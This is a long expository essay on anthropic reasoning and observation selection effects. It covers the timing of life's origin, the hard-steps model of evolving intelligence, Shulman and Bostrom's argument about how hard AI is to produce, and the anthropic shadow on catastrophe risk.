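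Part of the disagreement is about how late life could have begun. Flambaum, in a *Comment* on Lineweaver and Davis's paper, argued that about ten crucial steps separate the first organisms from humans. If they all have to fit into four billion years, the most likely timetable spaces them evenly, so the first one comes early however improbable it was. Lineweaver and Davis, in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, replied that this argument requires life to be old but not to have started quickly. If life had taken a billion years longer to begin, people would have evolved later, on an older Earth. This reply works if the planet is still habitable by then, but if the biosphere has 0.9 billion years left, a billion-year delay would have been too long.

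### Treating both rates as unknown

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve, and tried several values. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats that time as a second unknown. In his model, life begins at one constant rate and then produces intelligent observers at another, and both must happen within the biosphere's lifespan, T. He compares the extreme hypotheses that life starts very quickly and that it starts very slowly. Since each is a limiting case, people with different priors for the two rates will agree on the odds between the two hypotheses.

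One can derive a simple case of his formula from a picture. Let t be the delay between the first oceans and the earliest trace of life, and suppose that intelligence evolves very slowly. If life starts at once, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in T. Nobody knows when life began within the delay, so the time intelligence took to evolve is also uncertain by t. The chance that the evolution time falls within that range is t/T.

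If life is slow too, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is equally likely. On a graph with one waiting time along each axis, those pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that match Earth's record fill a square with sides of length t, so their chance is t² divided by T²/2, or 2t²/T². Dividing t/T by this gives the odds in favour of a fast start:

T / (2t)

The square fits inside the triangle only if the delay t is no longer than the time the biosphere has left. For longer delays, Kipping gives a more complicated formula.

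The 2 in the denominator comes from Carter's filter. If intelligence weren't needed for a case to be observed, a slow start would be equally likely to come at any point in T, and the odds would be T/t. Because it is needed, early slow starts are more likely to be seen, and near the beginning they are twice as common among observed cases as they would otherwise be. This halves the odds, so in this model the filter weakens the evidence without eliminating it. If intelligence evolves faster than in the model's extreme case, the filter matters less and the odds rise, which is why Kipping calls T/(2t) a minimum.

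In the 2025 paper, T is 5.304 billion years, the 4.404 billion since the oceans formed plus 0.9 billion to come. The last column of the table shows how the odds would change the view of someone who starts undecided between the two extremes.

| Earliest trace of life | Age, in billions of years | Delay t, in billions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start | Probability of a fast start, from even odds |
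|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.79 |
| Carbon isotopes in zircon | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 | 0.93 |

The evidence becomes less direct further down the table. The carbon inside the zircon is low in the heavier isotope carbon-13, as carbon from living things tends to be, but geologists dispute the explanation. In 2024, Moody and colleagues dated the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, by comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived. They used fossils and isotopes to calibrate the rate at which the genes changed.

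Odds above 10 to 1 conventionally count as strong evidence, and only the odds based on the common ancestor are that high. The convention exaggerates the difference, since raising the odds from 8.7 to 13 adds only three percentage points to the probability. Kipping finds that changing the other inputs wouldn't lower the odds much. If an unknown civilisation had already evolved 350 million years ago and left no trace, the odds would be at least 10.4 to 1, however long the biosphere lasts. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, they could be as low as 9 to 1.

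He cautions that the date of the common ancestor is a recent result that may not hold up, and that the odds apply only to planets with conditions like Earth's, which may be extremely rare. The first caveat seems more serious than his checks suggest, because the 95 per cent interval for the date extends down to 4.09 billion years ago, which would give odds of 8.4 to 1.

The minimum also rests on the assumption that intelligence depends on a single slow process. If it took several slow steps in a row, the filter would favour early starts more strongly. With about ten steps, as Flambaum supposed, the same reasoning reduces the ratio from 13:1 to about 3:1.

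### Why very low rates remain possible

Brewer (of the 2008 paper) and colleagues show that the earlier authors used different parts of the evidence. Their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, treats everything a person knows, including her memories, as two facts. The first is that someone with exactly those memories exists, and the second is that she is that person, as if drawn at random from all observers. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning uses only the first fact, and so strongly favours universes full of life. Adding the second fact removes that advantage.

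They apply this to N habitable planets. On each planet, life can begin at any time in a window of length T, at a rate of λ per billion years. The likelihood is the product of three factors. The last column of the table shows the most that each factor can favour a fast rate over a very slow one, if T is 10 billion years, the present is 4.5 billion years into the window, and life began 0.5 billion years into it.

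| Evidence | Factor | Most it can favour a fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody exists at all | 1 − e^(−NλT) | No limit, but only against extremely low rates |
| The present date, t_now | (1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) | 2.2 to 1 |
| The date of life's origin, t | λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt_now)) | 3.3 to 1 |

The present date matters because, if life is slow to begin, its start could fall anywhere in the window, and it won't have begun yet on more than half of the planets where it ever does. Brewer used only the third factor in 2008, and a simplified version of Kipping's likelihood contains the second and third. Neither is wrong, because someone who leaves out a factor has taken that part of the evidence into account in the prior.

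Multiplying the second and third factors gives

λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

When λ is very small, the denominator is almost exactly λT, the two λs cancel, and the likelihood settles at 1/T. At the other end, λe^(−λt) is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), and the denominator is then close to 1. The best possible rate therefore beats an arbitrarily small one by only

T / (e·t)

With T = 10 and t = 0.5, the ratio is about 7 to 1. It is the same whether the low rate is one origin per trillion years or one per trillion trillion years, because at either rate, if life starts within the window, it is equally likely to start at any time in it.

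Only the first factor can rule out very low rates, and it does so only when λ is below roughly 1/(NT), so low that life would probably have begun nowhere. With a million planets, that threshold is one origin per planet every ten million billion years. The number of habitable planets may be much larger, which would make the threshold even lower.

The cap of 7 is lower than the 10 that Kipping's formula would give for the same dates, mainly because the two analyses treat the date of life's origin differently. Brewer and colleagues treat t as the exact moment life began, so an extremely fast rate fits badly because life should have begun even sooner. Kipping assumes only that life had begun by t. His approach seems better suited to fossils, which can show that life existed at a certain time but not that it had only just begun.

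But Brewer and colleagues leave out Carter's filter. They assume that every planet with life has the same number of observers, however late life began, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. If the number of observers were instead proportional to the time left after life began, their cap would fall from about 7 to about 4.

Kipping's strong evidence and Brewer's open verdict are compatible, because the conclusion depends on the prior as well as on the odds of 13 to 1. Suppose a chemist considers twenty possible rates, each a tenth of the one before, and thinks them equally likely. Two are fast enough to start life early on nearly every planet like Earth, and the other eighteen are far too slow. She begins with a probability of 0.1 that life starts fast, and odds of 13 to 1 raise it to 0.59. If she adds eighty even slower rates to her list, she begins at 0.02 and ends at 0.21. The evidence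 is equally strong in both cases, and it makes a fast start much more probable in each. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) takes a similar view, that Kipping's analysis narrows the uncertainty without removing it.

Older fossils are unlikely to change this by much. For T/(2t) to reach 1,000 to 1, geologists would have to show that life began within about 2.7 million years of the first oceans, but the date of those oceans is uncertain by 8 million years.

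### Judging the evidence from before life began

Most of these authors agree that the existence of life on Earth, leaving aside when it began, shows very little about how easily life begins. The astronomer Daniel Whitmire disagrees in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). As he presents Carter's reasoning, Earth has life whether life is easy or hard to start, so the evidence has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses and does not favor either one.

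Whitmire considers this a mistake about the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein published general relativity, and they rightly count it in the theory's favour. But if people already know a fact, its probability for them is 1 under any theory, so it seems that it could never support one. Whitmire's solution is to ask how probable the evidence was before it came about. Three heads in a row are evidence about whether a coin is fair, even though the tosses have already happened. In the same way, he says, the likelihood should be the chance that Earth would come to have life, assessed before it did.

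To estimate the odds that life begins easily, Whitmire argues that the time life needs depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Two timescales with unrelated causes are seldom close. Of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes, for instance, only 38 have a half-life within a factor of ten of Earth's year. So life probably needs either much less time than a planet has or much more. In the first case, the chance that Earth would develop life was about 1, and in the second it was less than 1 in 10. Someone who began undecided should therefore put the odds of easy life at 10 to 1 or better, which means more than 91 per cent confidence. Whitmire does not use the early date of life on Earth, because he accepts that Carter's filter undermines it as evidence.

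Whitmire is right that a likelihood isn't 1 just because something has already happened, but there is another reason to put it close to 1. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) gives an example. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn while you sleep, and wakes you only when a white one comes up. You wake and see a white ball. Under Whitmire's rule, you assess this evidence as if the first draw hadn't happened yet. If a fraction p of the balls are white and there will be up to N draws, the chance that you will wake to a white ball is about 1 − (1 − p)^N. With enough draws, this is close to 1 for almost any p, so assessing the evidence in advance doesn't remove the effect of the filter.

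Whitmire assesses the chance that Earth will develop life, which is p. Carter assesses the chance that at least one of N suitable planets will, since whoever evolves there will find life on their own planet. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If life arises on one suitable planet in a million and there are a billion of them, Whitmire's method favours easy life by a million to one, whereas on Carter's view the evidence doesn't favour it at all. People ask about Earth because they live on it, much as the laboratory in the earlier example found run 7 by searching for a success. Whitmire's figure would be correct if somebody had instead picked Earth before it had life and then checked.

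Whitmire's closest analogy has the same difficulty. He asks whether your parents were using contraception when they conceived you. Your existence is good evidence that they weren't, because some couples use contraception and others don't, and most children come from those who don't. But whether life starts easily on planets like Earth is a question about all such planets at once. It corresponds to asking whether conception is easy for humans in general, which Whitmire answers the same way, again with more than 91 per cent confidence. But if conception were hard for everyone, there would be fewer people, and each of them would still find that their parents had managed it.

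Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can reach Whitmire's conclusion anyway, since there are more observers if life begins easily. He mentions this as a further argument, but calls it controversial. The assumption matters a great deal because his odds keep growing as the alternative rate gets lower, whereas the odds based on the date never exceed about 7 or 13.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, show that little follows from the point about old evidence alone. They accept Whitmire's argument but apply it to the whole observable universe instead of to Earth. If a theory predicts an average of n technological civilisations there now, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is essentially the first factor in Brewer and colleagues' likelihood. This chance is below 5 per cent only when n is below 0.051, so they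 can exclude only theories on which the universe would very probably have had no civilisation.

They then give a 97.6 per cent chance that n is greater than 1, but this figure depends heavily on the prior. Before they apply the limit, 26 per cent of the prior lies below 1. Nearly all of that lies below 0.051, so the limit removes it.

The discovery of life with a separate origin would be evidence on either view because, as Spiegel and Turner point out, people had to find themselves on a planet with life but didn't have to find life on a neighbouring planet. Suppose researchers showed that life arose independently on Mars within half a billion years, and suppose the rate there, λ per billion years, is the same as on Earth. The likelihood would gain a factor of 1 − e^(−0.5λ), which approaches zero as λ does. For a rate of one origin per trillion years, the factor is about 0.0005, so the discovery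 would favour a fast rate over that one by about 2,000 to 1. Spiegel and Turner assume that neither planet seeded the other, since a Martian microbe related to life on Earth would not count as a second origin.

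## Whether the steps to intelligence were improbable

Intelligence came late on Earth, although life may have started early. The first oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, and the planet has perhaps 0.9 billion habitable years left, so people appeared about five sixths of the way through its habitable period. In 1983, Brandon Carter argued from this kind of timing that intelligence almost never evolves, even on planets as suitable as Earth.

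He began with a coincidence. Astronomers then expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years, and human beings had evolved in about half that time. The two durations have no obvious common cause, since the pace of evolution depends on mutation, selection and chemistry, while the Sun's lifetime depends on its mass. Evolution might have needed ten million years or ten trillion, but the two durations differ only by a factor of about two.

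*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the possibilities that Carter considered. If intelligence usually evolves in much less time than a star lasts, people should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales is an unexplained coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it evolves, but anyone who exists must live on one of the exceptions. Carter preferred this last possibility because the filter then explains the match. The selection probability is 1 for a planet where intelligence evolves before the planet becomes uninhabitable and 0 for every other planet.

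### How hard steps are spaced

Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once one step is complete, the next has a constant rate λ, its chance of happening per billion years, so its expected waiting time is 1/λ. A step is hard if that waiting time is much longer than T, the period for which the planet is habitable. The chance that a single hard step happens within T is almost exactly λT.

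With several steps, the probability density for any particular set of dates is a product of terms of the form λe^(−λ × wait), one for each step. Every wait has to fit inside T, which is much shorter than 1/λ, so the exponentials are all close to 1. The product is then just λ₁λ₂…λₙ, whatever the dates are. To get the chance that all the steps finish in time, one multiplies this constant by the volume of possible dates. That volume would be T^n if the steps could come in any order, but only one ordering in n! is allowed, so

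P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × T^n / n!

The triangle of area T²/2 behind Kipping's formula is the case where n = 2.

Dividing by P corrects for the filter and cancels the rates. Among planets where every step finishes in time, each ordered set of dates has the same probability density, n!/T^n. Picking n dates uniformly at random from the window and sorting them would give the same distribution. The dates divide the window into n + 1 gaps, including the one before the first step and the one after the last, and by symmetry each gap averages T/(n + 1) in length.

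When all the steps happen to be completed in time, the hard ones take about the same time on average, however hard each one is. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrates this in *The Great Filter* with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The table compares the time each lock normally takes with its average time in the rare cases where all five open within the hour.

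| Lock | Expected time, in hours | Average time when all five open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In the successful cases, the easy locks take about as long as usual, and the fifth lock takes the same time as the fourth even though it is ten times as hard. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that a lock that normally took a million years would be just as hard to tell apart from these two by how long it took. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths, where several processes compete at each stage and the first to succeed determines what can happen next.

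### Counting the hard steps on Earth

The time left at the end is one of the gaps, so on average it is as long as the time between steps. If E is the time already used and R is the time remaining, setting R equal to (E + R)/(n + 1) gives

n = E / R

If 4.4 billion years have passed and 0.9 billion remain, n is 4.9, or about five hard steps. If 1.8 billion remain, n is 2.4, or two to three steps. Both answers are possible, because Mills and colleagues cite models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. In 1983, Carter thought about as much time remained as had passed and estimated one or two steps. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the number after climate models reduced the estimate of the remaining time to about a billion years.

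These estimates are much less precise than they look, because the remaining time is a single random gap. The probability density of the last of n hard steps occurring at time E is nE^(n−1)/T^n. The table compares this density for different values of n with its value for n = 1.

| Number of hard steps | Relative likelihood with 0.9 billion years left | With 1.8 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
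| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Even with the shorter future, the date of the last step favours five steps over one by only 2.4 to 1. The date is more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of steps, because a hundred hard steps would almost always have finished much closer to the deadline.

The limit assumes that a completed step stays completed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, consider disasters that can undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if disasters are frequent, the planets that succeed are mostly those that got through their reversible steps quickly, before a disaster struck, so more hard steps could fit into the same period.

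Fossils provide dates for the earlier steps too. Hanson found about five periods of roughly equal length between major changes. In his account, signs of life appear within 0.5 billion years of the Earth's cooling, and large complex cells appear 2.0 billion years later. Evolution speeds up after another 0.8 billion years, perhaps because of sex. Many-celled life leaves substantial fossils 0.5 billion years after that, and humans appear after a further 0.6 billion. He warned that the complex cells appear just as oxygen was building up in the atmosphere, so their date may be when they became able to spread rather than when they evolved.

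Mills and colleagues use the five steps that earlier authors proposed most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these steps average 0.84 billion years. Depending on the dates used, the shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion. Mills and colleagues count this regularity in favour of the hard-steps model, although they go on to argue against the model.

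The regularity is weaker support than it seems, because random gaps are usually quite unequal even when their averages are equal. If five dates fall at random in a window of 5.3 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them averages about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.8 billion. All four gaps exceed half a billion years only about 9 per cent of the time. So the record is, if anything, a little more regular than hard steps predict. This may be because of how researchers chose the candidates. Some researchers, including Hanson, treat roughly even spacing as a test that a candidate should pass, and a list chosen that way can't provide independent evidence of even spacing.

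### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead examines the difficulty of a fixed number of steps. In its main four-step case, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence roughly now. Earth remains habitable for another billion years.

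For each step, their prior gives equal weight to every power of ten in the expected waiting time, from about five minutes (a fast doubling time for bacteria) to 10 billion billion years. They then update on the dates, with the usual correction for the filter. The table shows how the dates change the probability that intelligence is reasonably common.

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
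|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. On these figures, there is an 89 per cent probability that the chance per planet is lower than one in 10²⁴.

Much of the support for rare intelligence over common intelligence comes from the prior rather than the fossil record. Suppose the expected waiting times for the four steps equal the times they took on Earth: 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. About 73 per cent of planets like Earth would then complete all four steps, so intelligence would be the normal outcome. After the correction for the filter, these rates fit Earth's dates about 1.3 times as well as extremely slow rates do.

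The dates rule out fast rates, since a step that normally takes 10 million years would hardly ever take 2 billion. The remaining possibilities are a small region where all four waiting times are close to the age of the Earth and an enormous region where at least one is far longer. Most of the prior weight is on the enormous region. This is a quantitative version of Carter's original argument, and it persuades only those who agree that four waiting times of about a billion years each would be a strange coincidence.

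Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that the prior would have to exclude any expected waiting time above about 16 billion years to give even 10 per cent probability to the view that more than one planet in ten succeeds. They consider that unreasonable, because a step that needs a specific combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. If each of N parts can be in one of two states, the rate falls as 2^(−N), so every ten extra parts make the wait about a thousand times longer.

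### Whether the environment caused the delays

Mills and colleagues think each step came fairly soon after conditions on Earth allowed it, and that the waits were long because those conditions took billions of years to develop. Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and complex cells probably needed a small amount. People need at least 53 per cent of today's level, which the atmosphere reached permanently only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Fire needs about 88 per cent of today's level.

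If the clock for human intelligence starts at that point, 0.4 billion years have been used and 0.9 billion are left. The formula then gives an n of about 0.4, so the timing no longer suggests that any hard step came after the oxygen. The steps before it might still have been hard.

Another reason to think the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't be very hard to evolve, but all complex cells descend from one ancestor. Mills and colleagues reply that other origins may have left no trace. A small amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and algae. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If the same thing had happened a billion years ago and the few resulting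 species had died out, biologists would now believe it had happened only once. This survivorship bias makes any ancient step look more unusual than it was.

A step can also happen only once because the first success prevents a second. The first organisms to make oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones before those could perfect the chemistry. Oxygen itself destroyed the conditions in which life first arose. Some researchers think that humans similarly drove the Neanderthals to extinction. In all these cases, there would be only one success even if the step was easy.

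This seems to count heavily against treating uniqueness as evidence, but it explains the timing less well. Hanson makes this objection in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, updated in February 2025. He grants that any one step might have waited for the environment, but he sees no reason why a series of such delays should be spaced roughly evenly, or why the typical gap should be about as long as the time Earth has left. Both would be expected if the steps were hard, and he thinks the second would otherwise be "a remarkable coincidence".

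His argument about the time remaining is stronger than his argument about the even spacing, because random dates are seldom as regular as Earth's. An environmental explanation moves Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. If oxygen usually builds up in far less time than a star lasts, Earth was oddly slow. If it usually takes far longer, oxygenation was a hard step, and Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of Carter's model would then still hold. So they need a process that normally takes a few billion years. They cite models in which oxygen rises inevitably once photosynthesis exists, but say nobody knows how typical Earth's pace is. A common cause would remove the coincidence, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed one in which the growth of a protective ozone layer depends on how the star develops.

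Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a simpler version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that the last two steps were impossible until late in Earth's history, so that both happened quickly once they became possible. This made fast rates more probable, but more than 60 per cent of the posterior probability was still on a chance of less than 1 in 10¹² per planet. This figure depends on the same broad prior, so it won't persuade anyone who already rejected that prior.

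Hanson's other objection concerns the absence of visible alien civilisations. His 1998 essay argued that something, which he called the Great Filter, must stop nearly all dead matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly across space. If every step up to humans is easy, the filter must be either an extremely unlikely condition that a planet meets or fails once, or an obstacle in humanity's future. He complains that Mills and colleagues don't say which.

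Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, respond that the usual list contains the wrong steps. They propose two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires a code and an interpreter that depends on that code, so neither part is much use until both work. In living cells, for example, genes specify the molecules that read genes. This is a plausible reason for a step to be hard, but they present it as a conjecture, and it doesn't give the rate at which such a step would occur.

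### What would settle the disagreement

As with the origin of life, the best evidence would come from other planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, astronomers should find that life is common on Earth-like planets, and that the younger planets with life have little oxygen in their atmospheres while the older ones have plenty. Signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers might find many planets with life but hardly any with oxygen. Carter accepts that finding photosynthesis on many planets could rule out his five-step and six-step versions. A version with two hard steps, both after photosynthesis, would still be possible. Oxygen alone couldn't show whether animals or intelligence usually follow.

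Evidence from Earth could also help show whether the steps were improbable. A second, independent origin of complex cells would show that this step was not astronomically improbable. Multicellular life arose many times, which already shows the same for multicellularity in general. Chemists might find an easy route to the first cells, which would suggest that this step was not so improbable either. Better climate models could also change the estimated number of hard steps. Carter says that if Earth will stay habitable for another two billion years or more, two hard steps are more likely than five or six.

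The hard-steps model can also be tested on red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as T^n, where T is the time available. A window 200 times as long as Earth's would make success 40,000 times as likely with two hard steps and more than a billion times as likely with four. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligence than Earth. They argue that otherwise a typical observer would live around a red dwarf. Because the universe is less than 14 billion years old, nearly all of those observers would live in the distant future, so the prediction holds only if people today should reason as if drawn at random from everyone who will ever live.

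### Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence is easy

Shulman and Bostrom consider the same filter because of an argument about artificial intelligence by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers probably could too. Their argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

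The difference matters most to anyone who hopes to produce intelligence by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, before any reduction from more efficient methods. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, the simulation might have to cover a million planets, which would take a million times as much computation.

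They then look for evidence that the filter doesn't distort. Under the self-sampling assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, people were bound to find that intelligence had evolved among their own ancestors, but not that anything like it had evolved on other branches of the tree of life. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, but their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. If complex learning had needed enormous luck, it should have appeared only on the human branch.

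This evidence covers only some of the steps to intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved once, and perhaps other features that made later intelligence possible. Their brains may also work in ways that evolution could not have developed into a human mind. No other living species has reached the human level, although this is weak evidence if the first species to get there usually prevents others from doing the same.

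The hard-steps model limits the role of luck in a different way. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other four happened at random times during the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those four came in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged is about 1 in 180. The chance that at least two of them came in the 560 million years since the worm is about 8 per cent. A long series of lucky breaks in the evolution of the brain is therefore unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom take this as some evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce once nervous systems exist.

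That support is limited, because the model restricts the number of recent hard steps but not their difficulty. One step between apes and humans could have had odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and its date would look no different than if the odds had been 1 in 100. Convergent evolution can't rule this out either, since the step would lie beyond anything crows or octopuses have achieved.

Most of this evidence hardly matters under the self-indication assumption, because in Shulman and Bostrom's example the assumption raises the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that it would overturn their result, but they don't adopt it, partly because it could settle scientific questions before anyone had tested them, as with Bostrom's two physical theories.

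However, self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth if intelligence usually appeared within a few hundred million years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it favours an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years. Something else must then explain why we see no other civilisations, and self-indication favours explanations in which civilisations like ours are common but hardly ever spread to other stars.

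## Whether past survival hides the risk of catastrophe

People could exist only if evolution completed every step leading to them and no disaster wiped out their ancestors. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid strikes and giant volcanic eruptions partly from the marks that past ones left on Earth. But if a disaster had wiped out those ancestors, nobody would be here to find its marks. The record may therefore make the planet look safer than it is, much as a surviving stock market makes shares look safer than they were.

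The astronomer Ćirković (2007) modelled this with two probabilities in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that the line leading to human observers would survive such a catastrophe. His example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, with a period of a million years, a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.1.

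Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and observers appear. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and observers appear on only 50. So 550 planets have observers, and 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is the kind of weighted distribution that Rao described. The selection probability is 1 for a quiet history and Q for a history with an eruption. The denominator, S, is the probability that anyone survives to study the history.

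The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the 9 per cent that the survivors find, a ratio Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter. For rare catastrophes it approaches 1/Q, so with a Q of 0.1 the record could understate the risk by a factor of nearly ten. As Q approaches zero the ratio grows without limit, because a catastrophe that always kills everyone never appears in anyone's past.

The missing part of the record is called the "anthropic shadow", after the paper *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The record is least complete for disasters that are both severe and recent, since life has had time to recover from older ones. An asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide struck 65 million years ago, and people evolved anyway. If a body 100 kilometres wide had struck in the last million years, there would be no people. Ćirković and his colleagues therefore argue that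 the absence of such a crater shows very little about how often bodies of that size arrive.

They expect the shadow to affect hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Their list includes impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. The problem is smaller when there is evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate how often a passing star would tear Earth from its orbit by studying the stars near the Sun, which would be there whether or not Earth had survived.

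### The evidence in survival itself

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation. Jack knows Q but not P. He also knows that life has lasted for many generations, and he can count the eruptions in the geological record.

Suppose Q is 0.1, life has lasted eleven periods, and the record contains one eruption. The table compares the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the frequency in the record.

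| Evidence | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasted eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The record has one eruption, given that life lasted | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. If P is 1/2, survivors should expect to find one eruption in eleven periods. But if P were 1/2, life would almost certainly have ended before the eleventh period, and the first row accounts for this. The total of 72 to 1 is the same as for tossing a coin eleven times and seeing one head. Q makes no difference to it, because the probability of surviving one eruption is 0.1 whatever P is.

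So the factor of 5.5 applies when we already know that P is 1/2. We should then expect the record to contain about one eruption in eleven periods, but it doesn't follow that we should conclude P is 1/2 if we find one eruption in eleven periods.

Ćirković and colleagues' own longer model supports Thomas here, though they don't draw his conclusion. They consider n possible disasters, each with a probability α of happening and a probability β of being lethal if it happens. The chance that an observer exists and finds k disasters in the past is

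[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × α^k (1 − α)^(n−k) × (1 − β)^k

α and β are in separate factors, so the deadliness of the disasters has no effect on the estimate of how often they happen. The expression is largest when α equals k/n, the frequency in the record.

The disagreement is greatest when Q is zero. Every survivor then finds a record with no catastrophes, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for estimating the risk. Thomas agrees that the clean record adds nothing once Jack knows how long life has lasted, but argues that the length of time is evidence of low risk.

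He makes the point by changing the fishing net story. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in a pond, its wide holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's long history is similarly evidence that the risk is low, because life is much more likely to last if it is.

### What each side has to assume

The dispute is over whether to divide by S in the general formula, where S is here the chance that a planet keeps its life through the whole period. With only one planet, the term in square brackets (the chance that there is any case to observe) cancels that division. So even someone who accepts self-sampling and rejects self-indication should give Thomas's answer.

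The case for the shadow is stronger if there are billions of planets and P is the same on all of them. Life would then survive eleven periods on some planets at either value of P, so the bracket is close to 1, the division by S remains, and only the second row of the table matters. An observer who finds eruptions with frequency f should correct it to f / (Q + (1 − Q)f), which turns 1/11 into 1/2.

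This also requires rejecting self-indication, which would favour a low P because more observers exist if P is low. Ćirković rejects it in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* on the grounds that the arguments for it are flawed or at best inconclusive.

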